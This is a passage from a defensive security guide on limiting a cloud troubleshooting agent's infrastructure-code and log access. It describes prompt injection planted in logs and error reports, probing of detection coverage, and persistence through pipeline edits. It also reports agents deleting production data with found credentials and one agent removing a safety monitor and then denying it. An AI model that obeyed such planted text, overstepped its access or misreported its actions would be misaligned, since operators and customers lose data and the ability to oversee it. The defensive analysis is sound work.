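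The second case comes from *Inside an AI-Assisted Cloud Attack*, a July 2026 report by the security company Sygnia. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a lone attacker obtained an AWS access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application. Over 72 hours, the attacker simultaneously searched for more credentials, set up lasting access, copied databases and disrupted services to put pressure on the victim. Sygnia estimates that the same attack would otherwise have taken weeks. Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks* adds that several credentials were active almost simultaneously from one source, and that the attacker kept track of what each identity could do. In effect, the attacker was building an entitlement map during the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* (2026) notes that Sygnia named no specific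 model.

The two cases show that an attacker may act on a map of permissions within minutes of reading it. A weekly review of the agent's queries would have come far too late in the Sysdig case, so the limits have to be in place before an attacker questions the agent. Neither case can show how readily a victim's agent would answer those questions, or how much time the answers would save.

Sygnia advises allowing cloud management access only from trusted locations, which would stop many thieves from using a stolen key. It wouldn't stop someone who makes requests through the company's agent, because the agent's calls come from a trusted location, so the tool also has to check which user is asking.

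Other measurements of speed vary widely. *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a simulation that the security company Skyhawk ran itself. Its AI went from a low-privilege role to control of a financial company's whole AWS organisation, using permissions that company had approved. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a real intrusion that included a burst of 56 calls in 141 milliseconds but lasted 16 days, so individual steps can evidently be very fast even when an attack is not.

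On 3 December 2026, AWS published a finding from a decoy MCP server that it had set up with fake tools (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*). An attacker's agent asked for the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, picked out the one that returned cloud credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes, including mapping the decoy's IAM users. The list showed the agent which tool would give it credentials, so a real server should authenticate callers before sending its list.

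Some researchers doubt that AI has changed much. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that malware was already spreading without human help that year, and argues that defending against fast attacks doesn't require AI. Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) finds that attacks that took weeks now take days, though their methods have changed less than their pace. I think the two views can be reconciled. A worm repeats one technique on many machines, whereas an attacker in an unfamiliar account has to read its permissions and work out a path, and models have made that reading much faster. The defence hasn't changed, though. If the fictional company withdraws the reporting role's leftover permission, neither a fast attacker nor a slow one can use that path to the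 database.

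## Judging infrastructure-as-code edits: changes that last

The fictional company's engineers normally change a role's permissions by editing the infrastructure code. The troubleshooting agent can propose edits to the same files, so an attacker who steers it could try to add a role or expand an existing one's permissions. Such a change outlasts the conversation and the agent's credentials, and it can remain after the company shuts the agent down. Security teams call this persistence, meaning an attacker's ability to keep access after losing the first way in.

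### From an edited file to a live resource

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three versions of the infrastructure that Terraform, the most widely used infrastructure-as-code program, works with. The configuration files describe what the engineers want. The state file records the resources that Terraform manages, with their identifiers and settings. The live resources are what exists in the cloud, and no single file describes them all. A plan lists what Terraform would create, change or delete to make the live resources match the configuration, and an apply carries out that list.

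*Running Terraform in automation*, a guide from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, recommends that a person review each plan before an apply in production. Many teams also run a trial plan on every pull request so that reviewers can see the change's effect. The pipeline discards this plan, then makes and applies a new one after someone merges the change into the main branch.

| Step | What happens | Whose permissions act |
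|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent writes the changed files to a separate copy of the code | The agent's repository token |
| Trial plan | The pipeline works out what the change would do | The pipeline's planning identity, which may be the deployment role |
| Review | An engineer reads the change and the trial plan | The engineer's account at the code host |
| Merge | Someone adds the change to the main version | Whoever may merge, which can include a program |
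| Final plan and apply | The pipeline makes the calls to AWS | The deployment role |

None of these steps uses the agent's own role. AWS's audit log records the final calls under the deployment role, so the pipeline should record which proposal, and whose request, led to each apply. InfoQ (2026) reports that HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted pipeline service, keeps the plans, policy decisions and approvals for each run.

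HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure changes between the trial plan and the final one, Terraform may apply changes that nobody had a chance to review. The pipeline should therefore pause after the final plan, show it to an engineer and apply exactly what the engineer approved.

### Merging as a cloud permission

HCP Terraform treats configuration files in a connected repository as trusted, according to HashiCorp's *Security model*. It doesn't check who wrote a commit or match code host accounts with its own. The code host's merge rules therefore determine who can use the deployment role. If the pipeline applies merged changes automatically, an agent that can get a change merged can do anything the deployment role can do, whatever the agent's own policy allows.

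A token that can't approve changes may still let the agent edit the rules that require approval. The company may also merge small changes automatically once the tests pass, and engineers who approve many proposals a day may stop reading them closely. The fictional agent's token should only let it open proposals. Someone other than the person who requested the change should approve it, and the approval should lapse if the agent later edits the proposal.

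Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after a disputed outage in December 2025 involving its coding agent Kiro. Amazon says the interruption affected only its cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times' sources, as summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, say that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours. Peer review is a sensible precaution under either account.

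A good argument for letting agents work through a pipeline is that a code change has an author, a history and a visible difference from the previous version, and engineers can reverse it. HashiCorp argues that companies should send agents' changes through the same controls as everyone else's, rather than have engineers supervise every action. But these controls don't help if the agent can find a credential that lets it bypass them.

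In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the hosting platform's interface. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the platform asked for no confirmation. The founder later said the company had its data back. A reviewer who approves an agent for pipeline work should also search the files the agent can read for forgotten keys.

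### What the repository, the state file and the plan disclose

An agent has to read infrastructure code to edit it, and that code contains the policies of every role the pipeline manages. If the company makes the agent ask an intermediary yes-or-no questions about permissions but leaves the same policies in a repository the agent can read, the intermediary protects very little. The company should move the identity files into a separate repository that the agent can't open. The agent can still describe a permission problem to an engineer, who writes the fix.

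Terraform's state file can be more sensitive than the code. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* explains that state and plan files can hold database passwords and API tokens. Marking a value as "sensitive" only hides it on screen, so anyone who can open the files can still read it. HCP Terraform keeps every earlier version of the state, so a password removed from the code may still be in an old version. Engineers can change exposed passwords. In recent versions of Terraform, they can also use "ephemeral" values, which Terraform uses during a run but never writes to either file. HashiCorp also advises storing the state remotely, encrypting it, limiting who can read it and logging each access.

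Permission to replace the state file can be as dangerous as permission to delete the resources in it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes an accident on 26 February 2026 that Fortune (2026) also reported. Grigorev ran Terraform on a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it again. Grigorev stopped the run, asked a coding agent to delete the duplicates, and pointed it to an archive from the old laptop.

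The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state with an older one, which listed the live infrastructure of an online course platform. It then ran Terraform's command for deleting everything in the state, which removed the database, the network and the automatic backups. AWS found a hidden copy and restored the data 24 hours later. Grigorev has since moved the state to shared storage, created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. No attacker was involved, but anyone steering the agent could have caused the same loss.

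A proposer can also learn from the pipeline's output. A trial plan shows which resources exist, and a failed check shows which rule the change broke. InfoQ describes agents that write configuration, run a plan, look at the result and try again in a loop. Precise errors help them. When Yang and colleagues tested prototype agents, those working through code sometimes used error logs to correct their mistakes. An attacker could use the same loop to learn which changes the company's rules allow, without any change reaching a live resource.

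The pipeline can return full error messages for syntax and ordinary settings. For changes to identities, networks or logging, it can tell the agent only that a named team must approve them, and show the details to that team alone. The agent then can't repair such a change on its own, but a person would have had to approve it anyway. Several refusals of this kind in one day should raise an alert.

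### Code that runs during planning

Some companies let an agent plan but not apply, because a plan isn't supposed to change live resources. This prevents many accidents but is much weaker against an attacker. To make a plan, Terraform runs providers, the plug-ins that communicate with each cloud, and may run other programs to look up values. The proposed configuration determines which providers and programs run. HashiCorp states that, from a security perspective, permission to plan is "equivalent to the write permission". In HCP Terraform, both steps run in the same security context, with access to all of a workspace's variables and state.

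Approval before an apply comes too late to stop such code. Atlantis' *Security*, the guide to a program that runs Terraform on pull requests, warns that apply approvals "are not enough" if attackers may submit code. A blog post, trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026), points out that mandatory reviewers and protected branches act only at the merge, when the trial plan has already run. The fictional company can reduce the risk in four ways:

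- A program reads the proposed files, without running them, and rejects any provider, module or external program that isn't on an approved list.
- The pipeline holds the trial plan until an engineer has looked at the proposal.
- The planning machine has its providers installed in advance and can't connect to the internet.
- The plan runs under its own temporary credentials, which can read resources' settings but can't change them.

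If the planning role is a general read-only role, it could open the customer database. The company should give it access to the database's settings and deny it access to the contents.

Even with all four measures, the planning machine has to read the state, so any harmful code that gets past the checks can read the secrets in it. The plan file contains a full copy of the configuration, the state and the variables. HashiCorp says Terraform removes secrets from its logs only on a best-effort basis, and anyone with read access to a workspace can see those logs. The agent should therefore receive a short summary of the plan, never the plan file or the raw log.

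### The Amazon Q Developer incident

An attacker exploited this kind of opening in AWS's own build system in July 2025, although the pipeline built software rather than infrastructure. The target was a popular code editor's extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically ran code from pull requests before anyone had reviewed them. AWS (2025) explains that the attacker used such a build to extract CodeBuild's credential for the repository.

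The credential could write as well as read. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted text instructed the assistant to delete local files, storage buckets, servers and IAM users. A syntax error kept the code from running. The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). AWS revoked the credential, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0.

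AWS then made it harder to extract credentials from a build's memory, but told customers that code in a build can still reach anything the build environment can. It strongly recommends against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors. AWS later published wider guidance on separate roles for test and release builds, tokens that can read only one repository, and manual approval before a release.

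In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that four of the company's public repositories had filters that were meant to admit only trusted contributors but used patterns that were too loose. Researchers at the security company Wiz showed that they could commit code to one of the repositories. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours, replaced credentials and audited all its other public repositories. A reviewer should therefore test a contributor filter with an account it should reject.

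The assistant itself also needed later fixes. Wiz found that a configuration file in a downloaded repository could start an MCP server and expose a developer's AWS credentials. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon now requires the user's approval before any such server starts, and limits which of the machine's settings the server can read. Opening a repository with an infrastructure agent can therefore be risky even if the agent never edits it.

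### Changes to look for, and a check for each

A reviewer can't study every proposal with equal care. These are the kinds of change most likely to give an attacker lasting access:

| Change | Why it lasts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New user, role or access key | It works without the agent | The identity team must approve edits to identity files, and a rule stops any plan that creates a long-lived key |
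| Wider trust policy | An outside account can take on an existing role | A rule compares every trusted account in the plan with an approved list |
| Scheduled job or automatic trigger | The attacker's code runs again later | A rule flags each new schedule, and a named owner confirms the job and its role |
| New module source | The module's publisher can alter later deployments | Before planning, a program accepts only fixed versions from the company's own registry |
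| Change to the pipeline | Later changes meet weaker checks | The pipeline's rules are in a repository the agent can't edit, and any change to its settings raises an alert |
| Removed logging | Investigators can't see later activity | A rule stops any plan that deletes or narrows a log |

Modules are reusable packages of configuration. HashiCorp notes that they have full access to a workspace's variables and state, so they have to be checked before the plan. Pipeline files need similar care because some programs, such as Atlantis, read their configuration from the pull request rather than from the main branch.

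An agent may remove logging even when no attacker is involved. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had deleted a safety monitor while copying existing code and then wrongly denied doing so. Reviewers should therefore read the change and the plan rather than rely on the agent's summary.

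Several of these checks are policies that a pipeline evaluates automatically between the plan and the apply. HashiCorp says in its marketing that an agent without special permissions can't bypass a mandatory policy, but in its security documentation it calls the same feature a set of guardrails, "not a security boundary". The two statements are compatible because a mandatory policy reliably stops a plan that breaks its rule, but can't stop code that runs during planning or a harmful change that no rule describes. The deployment role's permissions set a firmer limit. If that role can't create users or turn off the audit log, no merged change can make it do so.

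### A small fix to the monthly report

Suppose an engineer asks the fictional agent why the monthly report no longer reaches the company's outside accountants. While looking up the error, the agent reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It then opens a proposal called "Fix report delivery", which raises a timeout from 60 to 180 seconds and adds a twelve-digit number to a list in the reporting application's settings file.

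The infrastructure code writes the reporting role's trust policy from the list, which already contains the accountants' AWS account number, so adding the new number would let a stranger's account assume that role. The reporting role can still reach the customer database through the backup role, so the proposal would put the stranger three steps from the customers' data. The trial plan shows nothing to create, two resources to change and nothing to delete, which an engineer in a hurry could easily mistake for a routine fix.

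The automatic rule on trust policies catches the change. It checks the trust policy that the plan would produce, whichever file the account number came from, and stops the run because the account isn't on the approved list. The rule that gives identity files a mandatory owner doesn't apply, because the number is in an application's settings file. Comparing live resources with the code after the apply would show no difference, since both would contain the new number. The agent is told only that the identity team must approve the change. The team sees an unknown account number in a proposal about a report and can ask the accountants whether it is theirs.

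### Removing a change after the apply

A company that finds a harmful change after it has been applied has to remove it from both the code and the account. If an engineer only deletes an unwanted role by hand, Terraform will create it again at the next apply, because the configuration still describes it. Reverting the edit and applying the result removes the role from both, but not anything the attacker created with it in the meantime, such as a key or a scheduled job.

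Terraform can't find those leftovers because, as Yang, Guan and colleagues explain, it detects changes to the resources it manages but not new resources that someone created by other means. The reporting role's extra permission could have survived for years if the engineer granted it by hand in a separate policy. The cloud's audit log is a better place to look because it records changes whatever tool made them. Investigators can search the log for everything the unwanted role did, then repeat the search for each identity it created.

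Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSync, a system that uses a language model to read the audit log, infer what someone changed outside Terraform and update the code to match. Across 372 test cases, it produced a correct update within three attempts 97% of the time, against 71% for an ordinary agent. It averaged 80% on the first attempt. NSync treats the changes it finds as legitimate, so after a break-in it could write an attacker's role into the code. An engineer would therefore have to approve each change before NSync recorded it.

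## Judging log access: what logs reveal, and what they bring in

The fictional company's investigators would search the audit log to trace what an attacker left behind. The troubleshooting agent can read that log and the logs of every application. It needs them for most of its job, because logs usually hold the best evidence of why something failed. But they also contain information that would help an attacker, and text that attackers wrote, which the agent may follow as instructions.

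### What logs disclose

One log entry reveals little, but an agent can read thousands and describe the pattern. Application logs name databases, queues and internal addresses, especially in error messages. Audit logs show how access is used. For example, an entitlement map might show that the backup role can open the customer database. The audit log would also show that the role does so at two o'clock every night, and that nobody signs in between Friday evening and Monday morning.

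Audit records can also let an agent get around a limit on IAM queries, because every successful call in the log shows that the identity that made it had permission. An agent that may ask only yes-or-no questions about permissions could still use three months of audit records to work out much of who can do what. It would miss only the permissions that nobody used in that time, such as the reporting role's leftover right to replace the backup program's code.

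Applications sometimes record secrets by mistake, for example when a program logs a whole failed request, including the password. People then copy log extracts into other systems. Neowin's *Cloudflare joins growing list of companies hit by Salesloft AI breach* reports that attackers used tokens stolen from a sales chatbot to get into customer records at several companies. Cloudflare, one of those companies, told customers to treat any logs, tokens or passwords they had shared with its support team as compromised.

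An agent's session recordings can leak in the same way, because they contain whatever the agent read. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes research that found real credentials, tokens and personal information in publicly available recordings of agent sessions. A company should protect these recordings at least as carefully as the logs.

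### Detection coverage and the feedback problem

Detection coverage means which actions an environment records, and which of those raise an alert. Application logs reveal little about it, but alert rules, monitoring settings and lists of security findings reveal it directly. An alert rule, for example, contains the condition that triggers the alert, so anyone who reads the full set of rules knows what the security team watches for and can infer what it doesn't.

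An outsider who doesn't know the rules has to work them out by trial. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues), a study of AI agents that run IT systems, describes an attacker who knows nothing about the target and probes its public interface to learn which events it probably logs and what may trigger an alert. If nothing happens after a probe, the attacker can't tell whether nobody noticed or the security team noticed and is watching. This uncertainty protects the company, since any further step might get the attacker caught.

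The feedback problem arises when an agent can both act and read the resulting records. An attacker steering the agent can have it do something minor, then ask it whether the action left an entry, whether it raised an alert, and whether anyone responded. At the fictional company, several refused code proposals in one day raise an alert. If the agent can see the list of alerts, an attacker can learn how many refusals that takes.

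Hiding the list isn't quite enough, because the audit log also records what the defenders do. When an investigator looks up a role or revokes a key, the log contains an entry under the investigator's name. The security team should therefore work from a separate account with its own copy of the logs, and the agent should have no access to entries for the team's identities.

An agent's refusals can also give an attacker feedback. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports a laboratory test in which the security company Tenet had one AI agent devise an attack on another. Each time the target refused, its explanation helped the first agent find wording that the target would accept. A company can reduce this feedback by giving the same short refusal every time, sending the reason only to the security team, and alerting the team when refusals repeat.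 The short refusal will sometimes annoy honest users, but they can ask the team for the reason.

Troubleshooting agents do need some alerts. Pasquini and colleagues explain that an alert, such as one for an unusual number of errors, often starts an operations agent on a task. The company can give the agent the affected service, the time and the error without the alert rule or its threshold. It can also separate alerts about broken services from alerts about suspicious behaviour. Some alerts, such as one for a burst of failed logins, belong to both groups and should go to a person first.

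### Limits on what the agent can read

For the fictional agent, a reviewer might set these limits:

| Record | Why the agent might need it | What it gives away | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the failing application | It shows the error | Resource names, customers' data, stray secrets | The hours around the failure, with sensitive fields hidden |
| Logs of other applications | The fault may have started elsewhere | The same, for the whole company | One more application at a time, when an engineer adds it |
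| Audit log | It shows recent changes | Active identities, permissions in use, the security team's work | A short list of changes to the failing service |
| Alert rules, monitoring settings, security findings | Rarely | Detection coverage | No access; the company keeps them in a separate account |
| Records of the agent's sessions | To continue earlier work | Other users' questions, and whether anyone has noticed misuse | No access |

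As with IAM queries, an engineer should choose the application and the period, and a program outside the model should issue a credential that covers only those. If the company keeps 90 days of logs for the applications behind its nine service roles, it has 9 × 90 × 24 = 19,440 hours of records, and a credential for one application and two hours covers 2 of them. A password logged once at a random time would almost certainly fall outside those two hours, but the real risk is higher because programs tend to record secrets when requests fail, and engineers ask about failures.

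It is best for the application to remove secrets before it writes a log entry, because later copies then won't contain them either. A filter between the logs and the agent is a useful second defence. It can recognise tokens with a fixed format but will miss a password that an employee typed into the username box. When the company finds a secret in a log, it should change the secret as well as delete the entry, since it can't know who has already read it.

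The agent's session records need a similar rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records of long runs hold identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers to the full content, because copying everything is expensive at scale. This also avoids making a second copy of every secret the agent reads. If the company keeps the original content, an investigator can still follow a pointer to the exact entry that came before a strange action.

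The agent should also have no permission to write to logs, delete them or change how long the company keeps them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs, which works only if the agent can't alter those logs.

### Text that outsiders write

Anyone who can send a request to a public website can put text in its logs. The web server records the requested address and the name the browser reports, and a login page may record attempted usernames. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security logs are particularly exposed because much of what they record is the attacker's input. One request can carry both an attack and an instruction to the model that will later review it.

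*The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, demonstrates this on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for its cloud customers, which can summarise log entries. Researchers sent a request containing hidden instructions to a small program in a mock victim's account. When they used the assistant to explain the resulting log entry, its summary contained a phishing link. The interface showed the text behind the summary only if the user expanded it. A user could also have triggered the attack with an ordinary question, such as why an application was failing for some customers.

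Tenable described a worse attack but did not demonstrate it. The assistant could query an inventory of the customer's cloud resources, so planted instructions might have made it look for IAM misconfigurations and put the results into a link. An outsider with no account could then have obtained part of the entitlement map.

Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, says that the researchers reported the flaw on 19 December 2024 and that Google declared it fixed on 5 March 2025. Google stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links, which closes one route for sending data out. The model can still treat planted text as instructions, so a summary could mislead the engineer who asked for it.

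### LogJack

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models carry out commands planted in cloud logs. Shah placed 42 texts, each surrounded by realistic log content, in real AWS resources: application logs, stored error reports, build output, audit events and Lambda function logs. Of the texts, 26 contained an instruction to do something like widen permissions or send data out, 6 contained one to run an attacker's program, and 10 were harmless.

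The test agent could read the resources and issue cloud and shell commands, but Shah's software intercepted every command, so none ran. Each of eight models faced the 32 hostile texts five times under each of three prompts, which makes 160 trials per model per prompt. One prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems, another told it to report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the third told it to carry out any fix it identified. Shah ran the tests on 9 and 10 April 2026.

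The table shows results for the prompt that allowed fixes, except for the last column, which shows the effect of telling the model not to execute any fixes. "Verbatim" means the first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly.

| Model | Planted command, verbatim | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command after harmless logs | Verbatim, when told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
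| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but in 31 of 160 trials it ran other commands that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the hostile texts apparently changed what it did. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after hostile ones, which suggests that some of them came from a strong tendency to try to fix things. Llama ran dangerous commands after 44% of the harmless logs, so it would be a risky choice for this job even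 without an attacker.

Noticing an attack didn't reliably stop the models from causing harm. Sonnet recognised the planted text in 72% of trials and Opus in 80%, but both still ran dangerous commands in some trials. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a suspicious command, removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. Six of the eight models also ran planted commands that would have given an attacker control of the machine, though neither Claude model did so under any prompt.

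Telling the model not to execute fixes reduced verbatim execution of planted commands to nearly zero for every model except Llama, which still ran them in 30% of trials. This one-sentence instruction is worth including in any troubleshooting agent's prompt, but it is only more text for the model to read, and whether it works depends on the model. Withholding the tools that run commands works for every model. LogJack didn't measure whether a model that obeyed the instruction repeated the planted advice in its report, where an engineer might act on it.

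Shah acknowledges several limits. One person wrote all the texts and judged how hard they were to spot, and Shah used unvalidated patterns to classify commands as dangerous. The agent could attempt any command, so a more restricted agent would do less harm. Repeated trials with the same text tended to give the same result. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one text in all five trials and followed another in all five. Shah's 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 0% has an upper bound of 2.3%, assuming 160 independent trials. If all five trials of each text agreed, there would be only 32 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 11%.

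AI companies have also released newer models since April 2026, and LogJack's rates don't carry over to them. Shah published the benchmark, so a company can run it on the model it uses.

### Attacks tailored to one agent

A low score on a fixed benchmark can be misleading. Tenet later demonstrated a technique it calls Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, it succeeded in 90% of attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6.

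In that test, the attacker sent a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocked and logged word for word, including the planted text. When an analyst asked the agent to review blocked requests, the agent took the text for a genuine finding and tried to fix the supposed problem by changing the records that direct the company's web and email traffic. It could do this because it had one tool for reading firewall events and another for changing the configuration. Much of the difference is probably because Tenet could refine its text for one agent and one task, while LogJack's texts had to work on eight models.

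Tenet showed similar attacks through Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect errors from running software. Websites often contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers report errors to these services, and anyone who copies the key can submit a false report. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Because every visitor's browser needs the key, a website can't keep it secret, so a company should treat these error reports as text from strangers.

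The Sentry attack passed through two agents. Sentry's own assistant read the false report and presented the attacker's suggested repair as its own conclusion. A coding agent then relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's program. Having one agent summarise logs for another therefore does not protect a company if the summary can contain free text.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and Tenet sells protection against such attacks, but there is some evidence from outside the laboratory. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) says that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran harmless test code from an earlier version of the Sentry attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but that is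 based on the number of Cloudflare and Datadog customers, many of which may not connect an agent. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a possibly susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

Tenet reported the attacks to all three vendors in June. Sentry added a content filter, but the researchers say the platforms can't fully fix the problem themselves. They advise companies to block the agent's outbound connections by default and to have a person approve every command. Splitting the tools between agents would also have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because an agent with access only to the firewall log could not have redirected traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act.

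An attacker can also try many times, since sending requests takes almost no effort. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% of the time. The measured 63.0% is lower, which suggests that the model resists some attacks however often the attacker repeats them. Even so, a reviewer should ask for the success rate after many attempts, because the rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from a log that records public requests.

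### Filters

Several companies sell filters that scan text for injections before it reaches a model. Shah ran LogJack's 32 hostile texts through four filters. Microsoft's Azure filter flagged one, Google's flagged none, and an open-source filter flagged one, along with a harmless text. AWS's filter flagged none because it doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. All of them detected the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting. Shah reported the bypass to Google, which replied that its reward programme for security flaws doesn't cover ways around these filters.

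Scanning each field separately, without the timestamps and service names around it, may still miss most planted text. When Pasquini and colleagues did something similar, scanning each line of output on its own, filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of their planted texts, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm.

The planted texts were hard to catch because they resembled explanations of errors with recommended repairs, which is what an operations agent is looking for, rather than instructions. The researchers tested them on two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in three demonstration applications and with three harmful goals, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents recommended or carried out the harmful repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. Another model judged the outcomes, and the researchers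 found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

They then replaced their texts with ten well-known injection phrases. None worked, and the agent recognised an attack in more than half of the trials. Pandey and Bhujang found that plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never got GPT-4o mini to label a malicious log entry harmless, while false claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time without defences. Passing a test that uses only well-known phrases is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists injection.

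### Hiding the fields that outsiders control

Logs have an advantage over web pages and emails as a source for an agent. An agent summarising a web page needs the author's words, but an agent diagnosing a fault rarely needs the words a visitor typed. Pasquini and colleagues used this to build AIOpsShield, a program that hides such words from the agent. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts work, the program sends a unique, harmless marker through every public input it can find.
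2. It searches the logs, metrics and traces (records of a request's path through several services) for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that outsiders can write.
3. It creates a template for each kind of entry, which separates that field from the rest.
4. When the agent later reads an entry, the program replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. Engineers can read the original entry. The method also hides customers' names and mistyped passwords in these fields from the agent, so it limits what logs reveal as well as what they bring in.

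With AIOpsShield in place, none of the researchers' attacks succeeded. The agent also did its job almost as well, succeeding in 17 of 36 troubleshooting runs (12 tasks, three runs each) with AIOpsShield and 18 without it.

The perfect score partly reflects the test design. AIOpsShield looks for public inputs with the same software the attack used, so the defence was likely to cover whatever the attack could reach. A patient attacker might find an input that the software missed. Pasquini and colleagues answer that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code and add missing inputs by hand. This is a fair point for applications the company wrote itself, but weaker for purchased software and for services such as Sentry, where the whole report may come from a stranger. The templates may also fail on entries with no regular structure.

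### False summaries

An agent that cannot act can still mislead the person who reads its answer. Pandey and Bhujang tested this by giving GPT-4o mini synthetic security logs but no tools. The model either labelled each event, summarised it or recommended a response. Each test condition contained 120 malicious entries with planted text.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without defences, planted text that imitated the structure of the log led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries. When the researchers limited the model to prewritten answers, the figure was still 38%, because it could choose the wrong one. Across all tasks and types of planted text, their defences reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. They tested one small model on artificial logs, so the exact rates probably won't hold elsewhere. The misleading summaries rarely labelled an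 event harmless outright, so a check for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

Agents can also make a false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial by Pasquini and colleagues, the agent added the exact version of the company's web server to the attacker's explanation, which the planted text didn't contain. An engineer who saw this detail would have had good reason to think the agent had investigated. To guard against this, Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any conclusion that an event is harmless, and that a person review the decision in serious cases.

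### Log access for the fictional agent

The fictional agent reads logs that contain both customers' data and text written by strangers, and it can send data out by fetching web pages. Datadog Security Labs' *Q2 threat report, prompt injection, and fwd:cloudsec Europe* summarises software developer Simon Willison's argument that combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication makes data theft possible, and that removing any one of the three prevents it.

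Log access supplies the first two, so the company could start by turning off web access in any session that reads logs. It could then split the remaining work between a separate reader and the troubleshooting agent. The reader sees the hidden-field version of one application's log and has no other tools. It fills in a form with an error code, a time, the name of the failing service and the identifiers of the entries it used. The troubleshooting agent receives only the form and can propose a code change based on it.

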